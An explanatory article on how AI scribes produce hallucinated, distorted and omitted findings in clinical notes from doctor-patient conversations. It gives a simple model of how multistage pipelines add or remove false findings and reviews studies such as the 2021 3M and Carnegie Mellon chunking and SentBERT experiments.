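# Hallucinated findings in clinical summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and how multistage pipelines amplify or reduce them

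## Clinical notes, hallucinated findings and pipelines

A clinical note is the written record of a consultation between a patient and a clinician, such as a doctor or nurse. Clinicians use it to set out their reasoning and to tell colleagues what happened and what should happen next. Many now use an AI scribe, a product that listens to the consultation and drafts the note for them to check and sign. About 30% of physician practices used one by September 2025, according to *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025).

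Some draft notes contain symptoms, diagnoses, drugs or examinations that the conversation does not support. Many note-writing systems work in steps, each starting from the output of the previous one. Later steps can keep a false statement from an early step, drop it, or add new ones. Whether extra steps increase or reduce false statements in the finished note depends on how often each of these happens.

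### The parts of a visit note

The SOAP (Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan) note is a widely used form of clinical note. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, traces it to Larry Weed about fifty years ago. The Subjective section records what the patient reports. The Objective section records what the clinician observes or measures, including vital signs, the physical examination, laboratory values and imaging. The Assessment gives the diagnosis, or possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the Plan lists tests, treatments, referrals and advice.

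StatPearls warns that mixing up symptoms and signs is a common mistake. Stomach pain is a symptom and belongs under Subjective, while tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a sign and belongs under Objective. The distinction also matters for software errors. A false symptom misreports what the patient said, but a sign implies that someone examined the patient, so a false one may record an examination that never took place.

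The Subjective part includes the history of present illness (HPI), a paragraph describing the current complaint. It opens with the patient's age, sex and reason for coming, then covers when the problem began, where it is, how long it has lasted, what it feels like, what makes it better or worse, whether it spreads, what time of day it occurs and how severe it is. A review of systems often follows, which goes through the organ systems for symptoms not yet mentioned. These expected items make the note partly a checklist, so an experienced reader notices when one is missing.

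A *finding* is any medical fact stated in a note: a symptom or its denial, a diagnosis, a drug and dose, a test value, an examination result or a plan.

### From sound to signed note

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, watched clinicians use scribes in English general practices and hospital clinics. The clinician greets the patient, asks for consent and starts the recording, then mostly doesn't type during the visit. Afterwards the clinician stops the recording, reads the draft and corrects it. With a stand-alone scribe on a phone, the clinician also has to copy the text into the patient's record by hand.

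Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes how a conversation becomes a draft note. A microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, which the device converts into numbers. Speech-recognition software turns the numbers into a transcript, choosing words that fit both the sound and the statistical patterns of earlier speech. Other software may label who is speaking. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then writes the draft from the transcript and from instructions about format. These instructions often take the form of a template, which the user can sometimes customise, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. One example of an AI scribe is Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital built for its own clinics. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe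 Among Clinicians and Patients*, it transcribes speech in several languages, labels speakers word by word, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the mixed-language transcript into a note.

After the first stage, each part of the software works only from the previous stage's output and has no access to the visit itself. Kuhn gives the example of software that attributes a clinician's question, "Chest pain?", to the patient. Chest pain then becomes something the patient reported, and the transcript contains nothing that would let the note-writing model detect the error.

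A *pipeline* is a system in which one stage passes its output, called an *intermediate output*, to the next. A *single-stage system* turns the transcript directly into the note, with one model call or one trained model. A scribe that first transcribes the audio is already a pipeline if transcription counts as a stage. Starting from the transcript, the designer can use either a single stage or a chain of stages that might select the relevant utterances, write partial summaries, list the medical facts, draft the note, and check the draft. Early designers had a practical reason to split up the work, because BART, a common summarising model of the time, could read only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a typical visit transcript is longer.

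Audio recordings also leave out anything nobody says aloud. *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of 57 mock UK primary care consultations, with notes by the seven clinicians who took part. One note has "Looks well" under examination, which a clinician sees rather than hears. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* tested a simple remedy in which the physician dictated the examination details into the same recording after the appointment, before the software transcribed it.

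In the last step, a professional signs off the summary. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells users to check every note before it enters the record and holds them responsible for its accuracy. After sign-off, the organisation may delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Once they are deleted, nobody can tell whether the tool invented an examination in the note or the doctor carried it out in silence.

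### Six lines from one conversation

In this constructed conversation, a patient tells a doctor, "For about two weeks I've been up three or four times a night to pee, and I'm worn out all day." The doctor asks about burning, and the patient says, "No, nothing like that." The doctor asks whether the patient still takes metformin. The patient replies, "Yes, but I've skipped the evening one most of this week. It upsets my stomach." The doctor proposes a urine sample and a blood test that afternoon and promises to call on Friday.

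A scribe then produces a draft. Five of the lines below are in it, and the sixth ought to be.

| Note line | Basis in the conversation | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tired during the day for two weeks. | "worn out all day" | Faithful paraphrase |
| Nocturia, three to four times a night. | "up three or four times a night to pee" | Medical translation of lay words |
| Type 2 diabetes. | Nobody names it, but the patient takes metformin | Inferred finding |
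| Reports burning on urination. | The patient denied it | Distortion, here by negation |
| Abdomen soft, not tender. | Nobody mentions an examination | Outright invention |
| (Missing) Skipped most evening doses of metformin this week because of stomach upset. | The patient said so | Omission |

A *hallucinated finding* is a finding in the note that the conversation does not support. The burning and the abdomen are both examples. The burning is a *distortion*, because the conversation dealt with the subject but the draft records it wrongly. Writing "urine and blood tests done" would also be a distortion, since the doctor had only planned them. The abdomen line has no counterpart in the conversation. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes a similar distinction in text summarisation research between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add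 to it.

An *omission* is a relevant finding in the conversation that is missing from the note. It is not a hallucination, but it can do as much harm. A colleague who reads this draft alongside a high blood sugar result might raise the metformin dose without knowing that the patient has not been taking it. They might also attribute burning and frequent urination to an infection and prescribe an antibiotic.

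The diabetes line is harder to classify. An *inferred finding* is one that nobody stated but that a clinician could deduce from what someone said, and studies disagree on whether it counts as a hallucination. Most people on metformin do have type 2 diabetes, though doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem when they prepared ACI-Bench, a public collection of 207 role-played US visits with notes. Their annotators marked note text that had no basis in the dialogue so that software could delete it. But where a note had "diabetes type II" and the dialogue only "diabetes", they left "type II" in, as they did with several other additions whose removal would have spoiled the note.

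A human reviewer or an *LLM judge*, a language model told to decide whether the source supports each statement, applies these definitions to real drafts. The *review standard* is the rule the reviewer applies to a suspected error, and it can change the result considerably. In the constructed five-line draft, a reviewer who accepts sound inferences will count two lines as hallucinated (40%), while one who requires explicit support will count three (60%).

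*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term far more broadly, defining medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. That definition suits a survey that also covers chatbots and diagnosis, but it fits clinical notes poorly. If a doctor misremembers a dose aloud and the draft note repeats it, the dose is wrong but the draft matches the conversation, so the error is not a hallucinated finding under the narrower definition.

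### Why models produce findings that nobody mentioned

A language model writes a draft piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. What is likely depends on both the transcript and the patterns in the model's training text. Kuhn lists "overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns" among the faults that arise at this stage. In the constructed visit, tiredness, nocturia and metformin all point to diabetes, and many notes with those three items also mention thirst. "Reports increased thirst" would therefore read naturally in the draft, although nobody mentioned thirst during the visit.

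This mechanism has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* looked at summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery after a stroke. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Of the hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and another 31% gave the wrong reopened vessel. One model described an artery that the report findings never mentioned. The paper says the errors likely occur because such reports repeat sides and vessel names so often, which is plausible, but it did not test this explanation. Frequent mentions of left and right also give a model more chances to mix them up, regardless of what it learned in training.

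A SOAP template calls for an Objective section whether or not anyone examined the patient. *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* (2024) tested note-writing models on short dialogues that did not always contain material for all four sections, and counted the medical terms in each note that were absent from the dialogue. One model, LED, had not been trained on that kind of dialogue. Its notes were much longer than the human reference notes and contained many unsupported terms, especially in the Objective section.

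The measure is crude because it counts "influenza" as an error when the patient said "flu", and by the same count even the human notes contained unsupported terms. Such translations into medical language inflate the totals, but they do not readily explain why the excess is concentrated in the section for which the conversation was most likely to lack material.

Writing by section need not cause the problem, however. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a system that queries the recording separately for each SOAP part. The system came fourth in its track of the BeTraC note-writing challenge, and results from both the organisers' LLM judge and the team's own rough check suggested better resistance to hallucination, although the design is described only as "likely" to help. The outcomes may differ because asking what the recording contains about an examination is a different task from filling in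 an examination section. Giving a model a permitted way to leave a section blank probably also helps. When Yim and colleagues trained separate models for separate parts of the note, they used an explicit "empty" marker as the correct output for any missing part.

**Training notes often contain facts that are not in the conversation.** Developers often train or prompt a model with pairs of conversations and the notes that clinicians wrote about them. Clinicians also draw on the patient's record, on what they saw, and on habit when they write these notes. The notes behind ACI-Bench began as marketing demonstrations, and their makers had added details for realism, such as a blood pressure of 124/82, a list of denied ear symptoms, and a sentence saying that the patient understood and agreed with the plan. Yim and colleagues had these details removed. They also examined uncleaned notes from 163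 real family medicine visits. Annotators could link 84% of the sentences in those notes to something in the transcript, against 95% in a cleaned ACI-Bench sample. Some of the unlinked 16% are only headings. A model can imitate the style of the rest but cannot find their content in its input, so training on them rewards the model for making such content up.

### What happened when researchers cleaned the training data

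Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this last cause experimentally in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. They studied discharge instructions, the plain-language summaries that patients take home from hospital, rather than visit notes. The source text was the "brief hospital course", the section of the hospital's notes that describes what happened during the stay. All the data came from one Boston hospital.

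Two medical students near the end of their training reviewed 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by language models, marking every claim that the source did not support or that was otherwise wrong. They worked separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They found 286 such claims in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the language models' summaries.

The doctors had treated the patients and could read the whole record, while the annotators compared each summary with only one section of it, so the counts don't show that doctors hallucinate more than twice as much as machines. Hegselmann and colleagues state that such additions by doctors are common in practice and usually not errors. The 114 also combines five quite different set-ups, each run on the same 20 patients, with totals ranging from 8 to 52. The 286 items amount to nearly three per summary, which shows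 how much unsupported material a model is exposed to when it trains on ordinary clinical text.

The researchers then removed or replaced the unsupported facts by hand and compared models that had seen the original summaries with models that had seen the cleaned ones.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, trained on 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 |
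| Llama 2, trained on 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, shown 5 original summaries | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, shown 5 cleaned summaries | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, shown none | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the data cut Llama 2's hallucinations by 40% and left the number of missing facts almost unchanged, so the improvement did not come merely from writing less. Across 20 summaries, GPT-4 produced 14 hallucinations with the original examples and 8 with the cleaned ones, a difference the researchers call marginal. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with clean ones, which fits the idea that the original examples led it to add unsupported details.

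The samples are small, and the labels are uncertain because both annotators independently spotted only 59% of the hallucinations in the generated summaries. The models are also long out of date, so their hallucination rates don't describe current models. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

Llama 2 still produced 1.55 hallucinations per summary after its training data was cleaned, so flawed training data cannot be the whole explanation. In a worked example, the version trained on the original summaries produced an instruction to raise metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose the source did not support. Both versions' summaries wrongly included advice to continue antibiotics at home. Hegselmann and colleagues observe that nearly all the invented items in this example were reasonable advice common in such summaries, which is consistent with the first cause,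 facts that often appear together.

### Counting false findings through two stages

Suppose that stage one of a pipeline hands over N findings, of which a share e are false. Stage two keeps each true finding with probability k and each false one with probability s, and it adds g new false findings of its own. On average the finished note then contains N·e·s old false findings, g new ones and N·(1 − e)·k true ones, which gives

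final false share = (N·e·s + g) / (N·e·s + g + N·(1 − e)·k)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, stage one passes 20 findings to stage two, 4 of them false (N = 20, e = 0.2), and stage two keeps 90% of the true ones (k = 0.9). The table compares a second stage that catches most errors with one that lets most of them through.

| | Catches most errors | Lets most errors through |
| --- | --- | --- |
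| Chance that a false finding survives (s) | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| New false findings (g) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Old false findings in the note | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| All false findings in the note | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| True findings in the note | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| False share, from 20% at the start | 9.4% | 26.2% |

Rearranging the formula shows that the second stage lowers the false share only if g is smaller than N·e·(k − s). In the first column, that limit is 2.6 new false findings per note. In the second column, k and s are equal, so the stage drops true and false findings at the same rate, and even one new false finding raises the false share. To lower the false share, a stage has to remove false findings at a higher rate than true ones, which rewriting alone does not do.

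A distortion affects both k and g. When stage two changes "denies burning" to "reports burning", it loses a true finding, which lowers k, and creates a false one, which raises g.

The false share also does not measure omissions. Both versions of stage two lose 1.6 of the 16 true findings. Adding a third stage identical to the good one would lower the false share from 9.4% to about 6.3%, but would leave only 13 of the original 16 true findings. Each further stage lowers the false share by less, because it adds half a false finding of its own, and the lost true findings accumulate. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five commercial scribes in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors.

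To separate the stages' errors, researchers can give the later stage an *oracle input*, a correct intermediate output made by people. If that input has 20 true findings and no false ones, e is zero and every false finding in the note must come from stage two. The false share would then be 2.7% with the good second stage and 7.7% with the poor one. For the good second stage, the difference between 2.7% and 9.4% is due to stage one's mistakes.

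The analysis so far treats k, s and g as fixed, but in practice they vary. A stage that receives a false diagnosis may add symptoms to match it, so g measured on clean input can be too low. False findings also differ in their chance of surviving. In the constructed visit, a checking stage should easily remove a false finding of a broken leg but have much more difficulty removing one of thirst.

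## Summarising a long visit in chunks and rewriting the result (3M and Carnegie Mellon, 2021)

In September 2021, researchers at 3M Health Information Systems and Carnegie Mellon University described two pipelines that write the history of present illness from a full conversation. In *Leveraging Pretrained Models for Automatic Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Zhang, Negrinho and colleagues (2021) compared the pipelines with a single-stage model and concluded that working in stages reduced hallucination. The single-stage model never received the end of most visits, which weakens that conclusion. They also published some of the intermediate outputs, so readers can trace individual false statements from one stage to the next.

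### A model that could read only the start of a visit

The researchers had more than 80,000 de-identified conversations. Medical scribes listened to 1,342 of them, all from internal medicine and primary care, and filled in a simulated patient record. About 15 scribes wrote an HPI for each visit. The team used 939 conversations for training, 201 for choosing settings (the development set) and 202 for the final test. For each training conversation, they chose as the target the HPI in which 3M's own software detected the most medical findings.

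The 3M and Carnegie Mellon team trained BART, which can read at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 640 words. Of the 939 training conversations, 65.3% exceeded that limit and 35.5% were more than twice as long as it allows. The team also tried BigBird, a model built for longer texts, but it ran out of memory on their hardware at 2,048 tokens. When limited to 1,024 tokens, it wrote poor summaries full of repeated phrases.

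The single-stage system therefore used the simplest remedy and summarised only the first 1,024 tokens, so it missed any finding that came up later in the visit.

The cut also affected training. The scribes had heard the whole visit, so their summaries included facts from the part the model never received. For about two-thirds of the training conversations, the model was trained to reproduce a summary of the full visit from only its opening. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), published five months earlier, had warned that training a summariser without the source information can encourage it to hallucinate later. The uncleaned training notes in the previous section had a similar effect, but here the researchers' own cut removed the evidence.

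### Two ways to divide the conversation

Both pipelines use two BART models. The first summarises pieces of the conversation separately, and the second rewrites the concatenated summaries as one HPI. The pipelines differ in how they divide the conversation and in what the first model is trained to write.

**Chunking** cuts the transcript into pieces of up to 512 words. Each chunk starts with the first 128 words of the visit (the header), followed by a later passage (the body). An ellipsis marks missing text. A 2,200-word visit gives about six chunks if the bodies do not overlap. During training, the target for every chunk is the complete HPI.

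The chunks need a header because a passage from the middle of a visit often makes little sense without the opening, where the patient explains why they came. The team tested different header lengths using ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words a summary shares with a human one. Summaries scored 0.289 without a header, 0.323 with a 128-word header and 0.292 with a 256-word header. A longer header leaves less room in each chunk for the body, so a visit needs more chunks and produces more partial summaries to join. With the 256-word header, 34% of the joined summaries exceeded BART's limit, compared with fewer than 10% with the 128-word header.

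**SentBERT** works with much smaller pieces. It is named after Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare the meanings of two texts. To build training examples, the researchers split the scribes' HPIs into single sentences and compared each sentence with every snippet of eight consecutive turns in the conversation. They counted snippets with a similarity of at least 0.7 as matches, merged overlapping matches, and used the longest one as the input for that sentence. The first model thus learned to write one sentence from one snippet.

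A new visit has no human summary to match against, so the software cuts the whole conversation into eight-turn snippets, each starting four turns after the start of the last. The first model then writes one sentence for each snippet. A 200-turn visit gives (200 − 8) / 4 + 1 = 49 snippets and 49 sentences.

### Why the first stage produces false findings

SentBERT's first model is trained only on snippets that resemble a sentence in a scribe's summary, so its training data contains no examples where the correct output is nothing. In use, it also receives greetings, small talk and goodbyes, and must produce a medical sentence from each. Many of the 49 sentences will not be based on a real finding. In the previous section's accounting formula, the first stage passes on a large number of findings (N), and a high share of them (e) are false.

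Chunking has a different flaw. Each chunk of a 2,200-word visit contains less than a quarter of the conversation, but its training target covers all of it. The researchers hoped that, over many examples, the model would learn to write only what the chunk contained. But training rewards correct guesses about the other chunks just as much. If the header mentions diabetes, for example, the model can often guess that the scribe also wrote something about diet or medication. This problem is slightly worse in the first stage of Chunking than in the truncated single-stage model, which receives about 29% of such a visit.

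Zhang and colleagues added no filter between the stages. They expected the second model to learn which sentences to leave out, because it was trained to produce the scribes' finished summaries. That can work for sentences that scribes rarely write, such as remarks about the weather, but it works less well for false sentences that sound like ordinary findings. The researchers judged that SentBERT's second stage could not effectively clean up such noisy input. They also suspected that Chunking's second stage would do worse as the number of partial summaries grew.

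### One visit through three systems

The paper's main example is a conversation of about 2,200 words between a doctor and a patient with a bad cold. The doctor reports that the patient's HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, has gone from 7.4 to 7.3. They also discuss Viagra, Cialis, an old colonoscopy, the patient's work and travel, and life in Spain. The table tracks six statements from the published intermediate outputs of the two pipelines.

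| Pipeline | In the conversation | After stage one | In the finished summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chunking | Nothing about whether the patient takes medication as prescribed | Takes it as prescribed | Absent |
| Chunking | A cough, but no phlegm | Coughing up phlegm | Absent |
| Chunking | The patient suggests that the doctor might practise in Spain | The patient may go to Chile | Absent |
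| SentBERT | The doctor says goodbye and advises drinking water | Doing well and drinking lots of water | Absent |
| SentBERT | The patient will be around for nearly all of December | Abroad for a month in December | Absent |
| SentBERT | The patient does not want another colonoscopy but asks whether one is needed | Asks whether to have another | Wants another |

The second stage removed all five false statements, which is better than the researchers' own verdict would suggest. The claim about medication appears in both partial summaries the team published from this visit, although neither chunk supports it, so a second stage that treated repetition as a sign of truth would have kept it.

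For the colonoscopy, by contrast, stage one recorded the patient's question correctly, but the finished summary reported it as a wish. The second model may have introduced this error or copied it from an overlapping snippet that the paper does not show.

Both finished summaries also contain false statements that do not appear in the published partial summaries. SentBERT's says that the patient was not taking medication as prescribed, which is the opposite of the false statement in Chunking's first-stage output. It also says that the patient's blood sugar has been down for the last few days. The patient had said "For the last few days I've been down", meaning ill, and the doctor then mentioned that the sugar was falling, so the summary seems to combine the two remarks. Chunking's summary says that the patient currently works for a consultancy, but the patient only planned to do some consulting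 after the current contract ended.

The single-stage summary fails differently. Its first half describes the cold fairly well. The second half lists a history of hyperlipidaemia and hypercholesterolaemia (high blood fats and high cholesterol), a request for more gabapentin (a drug for nerve pain and seizures), and a series of denied symptoms that includes chest pain, breathlessness, palpitations and dizziness. Zhang and colleagues call this half largely a hallucination. The model had received less than a third of the visit. The single-stage summary mentions Viagra, which comes up before the cutoff, but not Cialis, which comes up after it. The summaries from both pipelines mention both drugs.

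For this visit, the single-stage model mostly invented findings, while the pipelines mostly distorted things someone had said. A distortion can be harder for a clinician to catch because the subject did come up.

### What the scores measured

The team scored all three systems on the 202 test conversations and had two domain experts rate summaries of ten others.

| | Single-stage | Chunking | SentBERT |
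| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| Concept precision, quickUMLS | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.481 |
| Concept recall, quickUMLS | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.417 |
| Concept precision, 3M software | 0.641 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| Concept recall, 3M software | 0.411 | 0.439 | 0.462 |
| Expert rating for hallucination (5 is best) | 3.88 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Expert rating for missing findings (5 is best) | 3.74 | 3.69 | 4.00 |

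ROUGE is a weak measure of hallucination. When the researchers compared generated summaries with randomly chosen summaries of other patients, ROUGE-1 was 0.245. Much of the score evidently comes from stock phrases that appear in almost any HPI. The scribes' summaries of the same visit scored only 0.292 against one another, lower than all three systems, although the experts judged that the scribes hallucinated less.

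To measure medical content more directly, the team introduced a concept-based metric. Software extracts the medical findings from the generated summary and compares them with a reference set drawn from the scribes' summaries. A finding enters the reference set only if at least three scribes recorded it, or all of them did where there were fewer than three. Precision is the share of findings in the generated summary that also appear in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the generated summary covers. The researchers ran the metric once with quickUMLS, a public tool that recognises many kinds of medical term, and once with 3M's own software, which concentrates on symptoms.

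Low precision can indicate hallucination, but it has other causes. If a patient mentions cough drops and only two of 15 scribes write it down, a summary that includes them loses precision even though the statement is true. The extraction is also error-prone. From one scribe's "diabetes mellitus type 2", quickUMLS extracted two forms of type 1 diabetes as well, and it counted words such as "sitting" and "like" as concepts. Both tools list chest pain as a finding in the single-stage summary, although the summary says that the patient denies it. A metric that ignores denials would not penalise a summary for changing "denies chest pain" to "reports chest pain". Concept scores are still used, however. *Speech-to-SOAP* (2026), which describes a model that writes a SOAP note directly from audio, reports one alongside ROUGE.

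The two versions of the metric rank the models differently. With quickUMLS, Chunking is slightly more precise than the single-stage model, but with 3M's software, the single-stage model is clearly the most precise of the three. Neither result gives much support to the claim that multiple stages reduce hallucination, so that claim rests mainly on the expert ratings.

The experts rated the two pipelines about a third of a point better than the single-stage model. They also rated the scribes' own summaries on the same scale, where higher is better. The fullest summaries, those with the most symptoms for each visit, scored 4.73 for hallucination, while two other scribes' summaries averaged 4.93. The fullest summaries did much better on missing findings (4.61 against 2.78). They may have done slightly worse on hallucination because a scribe who writes more has more chances to make a mistake. All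 three systems had trained on the fullest summaries.

With only ten conversations and two raters, each system received 20 hallucination ratings. Chunking and the single-stage model differed by about a third of a point on average. Agreement between the raters was also weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues blame frequent ties for the low value and prefer the correlation between the raters' scores, which was 0.63. That is respectable, but the difference between the systems could still easily be noise. By design, the raters also ignored errors in the patient's sex, which appeared in roughly 30% of the generated summaries. The team could fix these by adding a sentence to the input.

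### Why SentBERT did badly on precision and well with the raters

SentBERT has the lowest precision by both tools, yet the experts rated it level with Chunking for hallucination.

The two results differ partly because they come from different visits. The experts' ten conversations came from the development set, where SentBERT's quickUMLS precision was 0.433, slightly above the single-stage model's 0.423 and below Chunking's 0.476. But SentBERT was still the least precise on that set when measured with 3M's software, so the choice of visits cannot fully explain the difference.

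The rest probably comes from what each measure penalises. A system that writes a sentence for every snippet picks up many small details that few scribes record. Each one lowers precision even when it is true. An expert looking for hallucinations has no reason to object to a true detail, though they may find it irrelevant. The other scores fit this explanation. SentBERT had the highest recall by both tools and, of the three systems, the best rating for missing findings but the lowest for relevance.

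SentBERT's low precision is therefore poor evidence that it hallucinated most. The good rating is not strong evidence of the opposite either, because its summary of the visit involving the cold contained errors.

### Was it the stages or the missing text?

Unlike the single-stage model, chunking has a second stage and covers the whole visit. If the single-stage model invented findings because it lacked most of the conversation, any method of supplying the rest might have helped as much as chunking did.

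Several observations favour this explanation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the invented hyperlipidaemia partly to truncation, suggesting that the model had learned to fill in facts that often occur together. They also found that the single-stage model hallucinated more often in longer conversations. Five of the ten rated visits were under 1,024 tokens, so the single-stage model could read them in full. Separate scores for those visits would have provided a small but direct test of the explanation, but the paper gives only combined scores.

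In a second example, the team ran the single-stage model on a conversation from an earlier paper by other researchers, about a patient with diabetes who snacks late at night. The summary again says that the patient has hyperlipidaemia, which nobody mentions, even though the conversation fits well within 1,024 tokens. The team defends both this and "type 2" diabetes as reasonable inferences from the talk of insulin and HbA1c. That is fair for the diabetes, but insulin and HbA1c give no information about blood fats. More likely, the model added hyperlipidaemia because many patients with diabetes in the training summaries also had it.

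Truncation at the time of use therefore cannot be the only cause. Truncation during training still could be, because a model that has learned to fill gaps may keep doing so when nothing is missing. But a model trained on complete conversations might also have learned the same behaviour because the two conditions appear together so often. The 2021 experiment did not include such a model for comparison.

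The invented text is in the second half of the single-stage summary, which suggests another possible cause. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that hallucinations in summaries of long documents cluster towards the end of the output. But the effect was strongest in longer summaries and the study did not cover dialogues, so this tendency probably explains little in a summary of about a hundred words.

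There is also some evidence that the second stage helped. Chunking's first model trained on even less of each visit than the single-stage model did, and its partial summaries contain the same kind of inventions. Those inventions were later removed, which only the second stage could have done. Chunking also had better ROUGE scores on visits of under 512 tokens, which fit into a single chunk, so its advantage there cannot come from processing more of the conversation. On the concept metric, however, its advantage was largest for visits beyond 1,024 tokens and came mostly from better recall, as one would expect from simply processing more of the conversation.

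A year later, members of the same team published a result that helps in judging the size of these differences. *Extract and Abstract with BART for Clinical Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about selecting relevant utterances before writing. Its baseline was a single-stage BART trained on the first 640 words of each visit, using all of the scribes' summaries as targets instead of one per visit.

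| System, same test conversations | Concept precision, quickUMLS | Concept recall, quickUMLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-stage, one target per visit (2021) | 0.521 | 0.401 |
| Chunking, one target per visit (2021) | 0.532 | 0.395 |
| Single-stage, all targets (2022) | 0.625 | 0.405 |

Changing the training targets raised precision by 0.104, about ten times the difference between Chunking and the single-stage model in 2021. The new baseline still could not process more than the opening of a long visit. Training on all the summaries probably makes the model more likely to include findings that many scribes recorded. The metric also gives more credit for these findings, so the gain may overstate the drop in hallucination. Nobody reported a score for Chunking trained on the same targets. The new baseline scored 0.336 on ROUGE-1, barely ahead of Chunking at 0.333. The gap looks larger in the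 2022 paper because its row for Chunking repeats the development-set scores.

The 2021 results suggest that a pipeline that covered the whole visit probably invented less than a model that received only the beginning. This is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. The results don't show whether dividing the work helps a model that can read the whole visit, because BART could not.

### Models that can read the whole visit

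Current language models can process a full consultation at once, so chunking is now optional. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and two other models entire dialogues and asked for a SOAP note in one call, using 326 test examples that included visits from ACI-Bench and PriMock57. The study did not compare this with chunking, but it tested another intermediate step, the reasoning a model can produce before its answer. With reasoning switched on, the average similarity of GPT-5.4's notes to the reference notes fell from 0.515 to 0.454. Their scores from two LLM judges also fell, by 0.8 and 1.1 points on a five-point scale. These measures cover overall quality and do not isolate hallucination.

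Developers who have tried chunking with newer models disagree about it. In *SpecialtyScribe*, Goyal, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) report that splitting transcripts failed at DeepScribe, which makes an AI scribe for cancer clinics and others, because the model lacked the full context and contradicted itself. They give no figures. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends summarising chunks and then merging the summaries as a remedy for hallucination in long documents. Its advice is aimed at financial reports, where a chapter may make sense by itself. In a consultation, a patient may answer a question about a drug in the third minute and correct the answer in the twentieth.

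The closest recent measurement uses written notes. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small open models rephrase real hospital notes, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words. Another model, Gemini 2.5, then split the original and rephrased notes into single facts and checked them against each other. Precision is the share of facts in the rephrased note that the original supports, and recall is the share of original facts that the rephrased note preserves. The table shows the results for notes of more than 2,000 words. Its last column is approximate because it multiplies the average number of facts by the share without support.

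| Model and method | Precision | Recall | Facts per note | Unsupported facts per note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole note | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B, whole note | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B, chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 | 16 |

Chunking preserved many facts that the models otherwise dropped, but it also increased the number of false statements and their share of the total. Liu and colleagues explain that a model working on one chunk often fills in something plausible when the relevant information is in another. The first stage of chunking in 2021 had the same weakness, but the researchers had not trained the models here on mismatched targets, so missing context at the time of use was enough to cause it.

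This experiment had no second stage to clean up the result. For Llama, a second stage that kept every true fact and added no false ones would have to remove about 30% of the false facts just to match the whole-note version's share of false facts. The fact-checking covered a small sample and relied on a single judge model, and both writing models are small by current standards. The gain in recall would probably be smaller for note writing, because hospital notes are denser than conversation and because rephrasing is supposed to preserve everything, while a visit note should leave out most of what was said.

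In the same study, the researchers had a model rephrase its own output five times. Software that assigned detailed diagnosis codes from the text performed worse with each round, while predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days stayed about as good, so the repeated rewriting removed detail but kept the general content.

A model that reads a long text all at once can fail to use a fact in it, even when the text is within the model's reading limit. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested six model variants on questions about long patient records. Accuracy was 59.5% when the answer lay between 20% and 30% of the way through the record, and 37.6% when it lay between 70% and 80%. Both figures have wide uncertainty ranges, however, and average accuracy for the middle of the record was only two points below that for the rest. Because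 of concern about unused facts, *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models* cut simulated consultations into excerpts of under 200 tokens, although the models could have read far more. Its task was to spot symptoms, which usually takes only a few lines of dialogue.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates three kinds of loss: the model performs worse as its input grows, splitting a task loses information when its parts depend on each other, and combining the partial results introduces errors. Chunking helps when the first loss is larger than the other two combined. In 2021 the first loss was very large for a long visit because BART could not read most of it. It is probably much smaller for a current model summarising a 20-minute consultation, but the other two remain. Chunking is therefore harder to justify for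 ordinary visits, though none of these studies directly compares whole and chunked conversations with a current model.

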